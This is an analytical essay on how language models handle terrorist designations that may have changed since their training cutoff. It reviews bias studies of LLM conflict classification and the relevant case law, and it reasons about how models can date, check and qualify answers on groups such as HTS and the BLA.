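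The test used one question on one day, and the published account quotes only parts of the answers. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on another attempt, so the results don't establish a consistent difference between the companies' products.

### Measuring slant in models

Larger studies have looked for slant by giving models many similar cases. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested models on reports of political violence from 2020 to 2024, covering 1,000 events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon. The reports came from ACLED, a project whose researchers sort such events into six types, including "battles" between armed groups and "violence against civilians". The models had to sort the events into the same types.

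Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, labeled 11.25% of the Nigerian battles and 18.29% of the Cameroonian ones (62 of 339) as violence against civilians. It never made the opposite mistake of labeling violence against civilians as a battle. Llama 3.2 3B had a similar but weaker tendency, with error rates of 6.11% in Nigeria and 10.32% in Cameroon.

The one-sided result depended on the prompt, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. When Muki and Owolabi added three worked examples for the Cameroonian events, Gemma mislabeled only 22 battles, but it also labeled nine attacks on civilians as battles. With five examples, it mislabeled 34 battles and seven attacks on civilians. The result also doesn't show a bias against rebels in particular, because Gemma wrongly reported violence against civilians at about the same rate for state forces and non-state groups.

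Other models did treat state forces and non-state groups differently. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognize real violence against civilians when state forces had committed it. Llama wrongly attributed such violence to non-state groups 17.7 points more often than to the state.

The paper's claim that models excuse state actors about 36% more often "in identical tactical contexts" is less reliable. That figure compares how often each kind of actor received the violence label, so it includes real differences in what the actors did. AfroConfliBERT, a model the researchers trained on African conflict data, labelled 97% of the Nigerian events correctly and still had a gap of nearly 31 points, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the events themselves.

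Loaded wording also changed some classifications. Adding "using excessive force" to Nigerian reports changed the label in 19.3% of cases, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. For Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed it in four of six cases, a small sample. The word "terrorist" in a news report could plausibly have a similar effect.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) studied whether models favor some countries over others. They invented 61 scenarios of aggression, war crimes and other violations of international law, and gave each model two versions of each, with the countries' roles reversed. For example, Russia's forces attack Ukraine in one version, and Ukraine's forces do the same to Russia in the other. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or write a legal defense of one side.

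Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each pair of answers for differences in wording, perceived severity, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility. It scored each of these five from 0 to 3, so a pair's inconsistency score could reach 15. All seven open models in the study had higher inconsistency scores for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

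Models' answers differed considerably even when the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the others, so about two-thirds of a point on average was linked to real disputes.

Some of the inconsistency came from a model answering for one country but not the other. Qwen3.5-122B rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs. The scores were highest for China and Taiwan, at 5.33, followed closely by Russia and Ukraine. Using a language model, Claude, as the judge could introduce bias, but hiding the countries' names from it hardly changed its scores.

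Both studies examine how models describe violence, not whether they describe terrorist designations correctly. ACLED's "battle" means a clash between armed groups. Muki and Owolabi treat such clashes as legitimate violence, but the label doesn't establish that either side had a just cause or obeyed the laws of war. *Poli-Bias* compares states and omits armed groups. Its scores measure unequal treatment, so a model that is equally wrong about both countries can score well. Neither study compares how models treat a group before and after delisting, or tests the commercial chatbots in the Hezbollah dispute.

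## What a model should answer when a designation may have changed

How careful a model needs to be depends first on what the user wants to do. Some questions about an armed group have the same answer whatever its current legal status. A model with an old training cutoff can safely explain why the US listed al-Nusra in 2012, but it can't safely tell an exporter whether HTS is still under sanctions.

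### Five kinds of request

| Request | Example | Does current status matter? | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Why did the US list al-Nusra in 2012? | No | Answer, with dates |
| Present legal status | Is HTS on a US terrorist list? | Completely | Look it up, or give the last known status and its date |
| Advice on payments, contracts or travel | May our charity pay this ministry's road fee? | Completely, and the user will act on the answer | Look it up, and send the user to the official list before any money moves |
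| Persuasive writing for a group | Write an article urging the US to delist this group | Partly | Usually help, unless the text promotes violence or the user is working for a listed group |
| Help with violence | Plan an attack on a police station | No | Refuse |

This sorting is an argument from laws and developers' rules, without experimental evidence. Legal and financial advice depends most on the lists, because a change of status reverses the answer, and a user who relies on the old answer may lose money or go to prison.

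Some questions about the past also have legal consequences. A lawyer whose client paid the Houthis in 2022 needs to know the group's status that year, which later listings don't change.

Travel advice can require checking more than the terrorist lists. Suppose a former clerk in an HTS office wants a US visa. Both US listings of HTS have ended, but the clerk could still be inadmissible under immigration law's broader definition of a terrorist organization, which covered the ANC until 2008. If a model answered "HTS is off the lists, so you're fine," it would be correct about the lists, but the clerk could be refused a visa after relying on that answer.

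### Why help with violence shouldn't depend on a list

The US removed HTS from the FTO list on 8 July 2025. This gave models no reason to start helping with bombings, since a bomb in a market would kill the same people whether or not the group was listed. If refusals depended on the list, someone could try to get help with an attack by claiming that the group had just been delisted. OpenAI's rule against facilitating violence and terrorism makes no exception for unlisted groups.

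This rule applies even when an armed struggle may be just, because a model can't verify who is asking or what the real target is. One objection is that a chatbot following it in 1985 would have refused to help the ANC's armed wing attack a military target. But that same year, ANC fighters bombed a shopping center in Amanzimtoti. Refusing to plan an attack doesn't require the model to judge the cause, which it can still discuss.

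In practice, the rule favors governments over rebels. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, and no rebel army can sign such a contract. Treating the two sides equally seems worse than this unfairness, because a developer would have to decide which rebels deserve help based on requests it can't check.

### Treating a delisted group as listed

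The first kind of error is treating something lawful as illegal. Mondaq's *U.S. Eases Restrictions On Commercial Engagement With Syria* reports that, according to official US guidance, sanctions generally no longer prevent most business involving Syria. A model that still treats HTS as an SDGT might advise an American company to turn down a legal contract with a Syrian ministry. It might also tell a British writer that writing an article favorable to HTS is a crime, which it could have been before October 2025.

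The error can spread when companies build a model into their procedures. After the August 2026 removal, Baker McKenzie advised companies to consider updating the records they use to screen business partners. If the screening software relied on a model's stored knowledge, it could keep flagging Syrian ministries even after the company had corrected those records.

A model shouldn't overcorrect and treat everyone in Syria as free of sanctions. Assad and his associates, affiliates of ISIS and al-Qaeda, and many others are still on US lists. Under US rules, a company is also blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it. If one such person owns 30% of a trucking firm and another owns 25%, Americans can't legally pay the firm, even though it isn't on any list and a search for "HTS" wouldn't reveal the problem.

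### Treating a newly listed group as unlisted

The opposite error can expose users to prosecution, even if they are helping a group pursue peaceful ends. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Two American citizens and six organizations wanted to work with the Tamil Tigers and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought for an independent Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey. The US had listed both groups in 1997. The plaintiffs planned to teach PKK members how to settle disputes through international law and petition the United Nations, and offered to help the Tigers negotiate peace with the Sri Lankan government.

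The plaintiffs argued that when support takes the form of speech, prosecutors should have to prove an intent to further a group's violence. The Court rejected this argument six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Congress had required only that a defendant know of the designation or know that the group engages in terrorism. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have protected such speech unless the speaker knew or intended that it would assist terrorism.

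The plaintiffs had also argued that the law was too vague for them to know what it banned. A lower court had agreed with them about the terms "training", "expert advice or assistance" and "service", as the ICRC's *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* recounts. The Supreme Court found the terms clear enough for what the plaintiffs wanted to do, and drew two distinctions that matter for a chatbot's advice:

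- Teaching a listed group a "specific skill", such as how to petition the UN, is a crime. Passing on general knowledge is not.
- Anyone may argue for a listed group's cause independently. Doing so under the group's direction, or in coordination with it, is an illegal "service".

A model can help an American who decides on her own to write an article urging the US to delist the PKK. If the PKK commissioned the article, the model should warn her that writing it may be a crime. The Court didn't decide how much contact with a group amounts to coordination, because the plaintiffs had described their plans too generally. A model can't settle that question either, so if she has been in contact with the PKK about the article, it should refer her to a lawyer.

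The Charity & Security Network reads the ruling as banning a broad range of contact with listed groups, including attempts at peacebuilding. The Court's reasoning points that way, but the Court ruled only on the plaintiffs' planned activities and left harder cases for later. By the time it ruled, the Tigers had lost their war and the plaintiffs had dropped a plan to teach them how to claim tsunami aid. The group was still listed, so the law still applied to any help the plaintiffs hoped to give it abroad.

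#### The Balochistan Liberation Army

The Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA), a separatist group in southwestern Pakistan, became an FTO in August 2025. Rubio (2025) announced the decision on 11 August in *Terrorist Designation of The Majeed Brigade*, and the Congressional Research Service dates the listing to 12 August. The group was still on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's chart of FTOs in July 2026.

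Suppose an American mediator asks a model with a June 2025 cutoff whether she may teach BLA negotiators how to use international law. The model answers that the BLA isn't an FTO, so the material support law doesn't cover her workshop. That was correct in June 2025, but the BLA has been an FTO since 12 August, and the workshop would now closely resemble the training that the Supreme Court said Congress could punish.

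The model's mistake would probably not protect the mediator in court if she knew about the group's attacks. According to Rubio, the BLA claimed suicide attacks near Karachi's airport in 2024. A mediator who knew the group well enough to teach its negotiators would almost certainly have heard of those attacks.

The BLA had been an SDGT since 2019, so the mediator should have asked OFAC about a license even in June 2025. A model whose training data included the 2019 designation could have warned her about the sanctions but still missed the more serious crime. The August decision also added the Majeed Brigade, the BLA's suicide squad, to both lists as an alias for the BLA. A model with an earlier cutoff might therefore treat the brigade as a separate, unlisted organization.

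### Which error is worse?

For the user, wrongly treating a group as unlisted is usually worse than wrongly treating it as listed, because the first error can lead to a prison sentence and the second to a lost contract. Much of the harm from wrongly treating a group as listed falls on other people, such as families waiting for aid.

Prosecutions are also fairly rare. In 2010, the US government told the Supreme Court that it had charged about 150 people under the material support law in the law's first 14 years, or about 11 a year. Nobody has made a comparable count of the lawful payments and deliveries that people called off because they wrongly believed a group was listed, so the total harm from each kind of error is unknown.

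A developer could tell its models always to assume that a group is still listed, which would protect users but disadvantage people in places like Syria. That rule is reasonable when a model is about to approve a payment and can't check the lists, but it is a poor one for answering questions, because the model can give the old status with its date and let the user check whether it still holds.

### A question about HTS in December 2026

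Suppose a user in December 2026 asks a model with a January 2025 cutoff, "Is HTS a terrorist organization?" The user doesn't say why they are asking, and no list has changed since early October.

#### Without search

A model that answers only "yes" is repeating what was true in January 2025, when the US, the UN, Britain and Canada all listed HTS. All four have since removed it, and the user can't tell from the answer that the information is almost two years old.

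The model could instead refuse to say whether HTS is a terrorist organization. That avoids a false statement but withholds useful information. The user also can't tell whether the model lacks current information or is avoiding a political subject, and doesn't learn where to check.

A better answer would be:

> In January 2025, when my information ends, HTS was on the terrorist lists of the US, the UN, Britain and Canada. It had just overthrown Bashar al-Assad and announced its dissolution, so some of those listings may have ended. I recommend checking both the State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations and OFAC's sanctions search for its current US status, especially before you pay or sign anything.

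Every sentence in this answer is still true in December 2026. The answer doesn't give the current status, which is a real drawback, but it gives an exporter enough information to find out in a few minutes. A student writing about the Syrian war may not need any more than this.

The developer should include the cutoff date in the model's instructions to make this answer possible, because models often get the date wrong. A real model's training data might also contain little about Assad's fall, which came only weeks before the cutoff. The model's answer would then lack the best reason to suspect a change, which makes the cutoff date even more important.

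#### With search

With search, the model has no good reason to refuse, and a flat "yes" would mean that it had found an old page or ignored a new one. A flat "no" would be correct for the four listing bodies but could mislead a charity that was about to pay a former HTS commander who is still under sanctions. A fuller answer would be:

> The US, the UN, Britain and Canada no longer designate HTS as a terrorist group. The US took it off its list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations on 8 July 2025 and ended its other terrorist designation on 24 August 2026. Britain and Canada removed HTS in late 2025, and the UN did so in February 2026. Russia still banned it in August 2026. I checked the US, UN, British and Canadian lists today. Some former members are still under US sanctions, so it's worth checking the name of anyone you plan to pay. The removals don't change the group's history. HTS grew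 out of al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which carried out suicide bombings.

The last sentence is there because the user may be asking about the group's conduct rather than its legal status. The answer still leaves out details that some users might need. In Britain, for example, the ban on the older name "al-Nusrah Front" may still be in force.

To give those dates correctly, the model should read the official notices. The summary line of *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years* (Watkins, 2026) describes the August decision as revoking the group's designation as a "foreign terrorist organisation". The wording may just be loose, but the US had ended the FTO designation 13 months earlier, and the August decision concerned the SDGT list. A model that took the line literally would give the wrong date for the FTO removal. If it had also read that the US kept the SDGT listing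 after revoking the FTO designation, it might conclude that HTS was still an SDGT.

### When a user reports a change

Users sometimes know about a change that isn't in a model's training data. Suppose a user tells the January 2025 model that the US has taken HTS off its terrorist lists. The model can't confirm this without searching, but it has no good reason to deny it. ChatGPT made that mistake when it denied the attack on Caracas, treating its old information as proof that a later event hadn't occurred.

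Believing every report would also be a mistake, and GPT-5 often accepted false details in the Stanford researchers' news tests. Nobody appears to have run such a test on terrorist designations, so recommendations for how a model should handle these claims rest on argument rather than test results.

The simplest approach is to let the user's claim change what the model describes, but not what it will help with. The model could answer, "That may be right, because my information ends in January 2025. If the US has removed HTS from both lists, Americans generally no longer need a license to deal with it." This explains the consequence of the claim without vouching for it. Someone who made the claim up would learn only general legal information.

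Helping to send money requires more caution. If a user claims that the US delisted the BLA last week and wants help arranging a transfer to it, the model should search first. Without a search tool, it can explain how sanctions work and point to OFAC's website, but it shouldn't help arrange the payment. This delays an honest user by a few minutes and, if the claim is false, keeps the model from helping with a serious crime.

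A user's claim that a group is off a list makes no difference to a request for help with violence, so the user gains nothing by lying. The same is true if the user pastes in a forged government notice. Under the Model Spec, quoted text has no authority to instruct a model unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. A genuine notice can be evidence that a group is off a list, but it doesn't make helping with an attack acceptable.

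People can also invent a listing. Someone might claim that the US has just designated a rival charity and ask the model to write to the charity's donors. If the model believed this and wrote the letter, it could ruin an innocent organization. A claim of a new listing therefore needs checking as much as a claim of delisting, even though accepting it seems more cautious.

### Do constant warnings make answers useless?

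If a model attached the same warning to every answer about an armed group, most of those warnings would be unnecessary, because an average FTO listing has only about a 2.8% chance of having ended two years after the model's cutoff. People who see the same warning every time may stop reading it and miss the few cases where it matters.

The usual reply is that warnings should become stronger when there are signs of change, such as a peace agreement, an announced dissolution or a seizure of power. HTS left the FTO list seven months after it seized power. Suppose groups are removed after such events at a tenth of the rate this implies, or about 0.17 a year. The chance that a listing has ended within two years is then 1 − exp(−0.34), or 29%, so a warning would be justified about ten times as often as for an average group, for which the chance is 2.8%. The 2.8% is estimated from actual removals,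 but the 29% depends on an assumed rate and only illustrates the argument.

A group's behavior can mislead a model about whether its designation has changed. The PKK announced its dissolution in May 2025, but it was still on the US chart of FTOs in July 2026. The Houthis left the FTO list in 2021 because a new US administration took office, and nothing they had done would have alerted a model to the change. New listings may also follow diplomacy. Bloomberg's *US Names Outlawed Pakistani Group as Terrorist Organization* (2025) notes that the BLA's listing came soon after Pakistan's army chief visited the US, as relations between the two countries improved. Pakistan had long wanted other countries to outlaw the group. The timing doesn't prove that diplomacy caused the listing, but a model that watched only the BLA's behavior could have missed an important clue.

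When a model states a group's designation status without looking it up, it should always give the date of its information, such as "as of January 2025". The date helps even when the model has seen no sign of change. The model can keep longer warnings for groups whose situation has changed and for users who are about to act on the answer.

Whether a search is worthwhile also depends on how much the user has at stake. If q is the chance that a stored listing has ended and B is the harm from wrongly treating the group as listed, the expected harm from not checking is q × B. A search is worthwhile when this harm outweighs the time and money the search takes. For a casual question about a group with no sign of change, both q and B are small, so an answer that states the date of its information may be enough. If a charity is about to cancel a food delivery, B is large enough to justify a search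 even when q is only 2.8%.

The same reasoning applies to a group stored as unlisted, with q replaced by the chance that a government has since listed it. That chance is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many unlisted groups are candidates. But the possible harm includes a long prison sentence, so a model should check before advising anyone to pay or train an armed group, even if it has no record of the group ever being listed.
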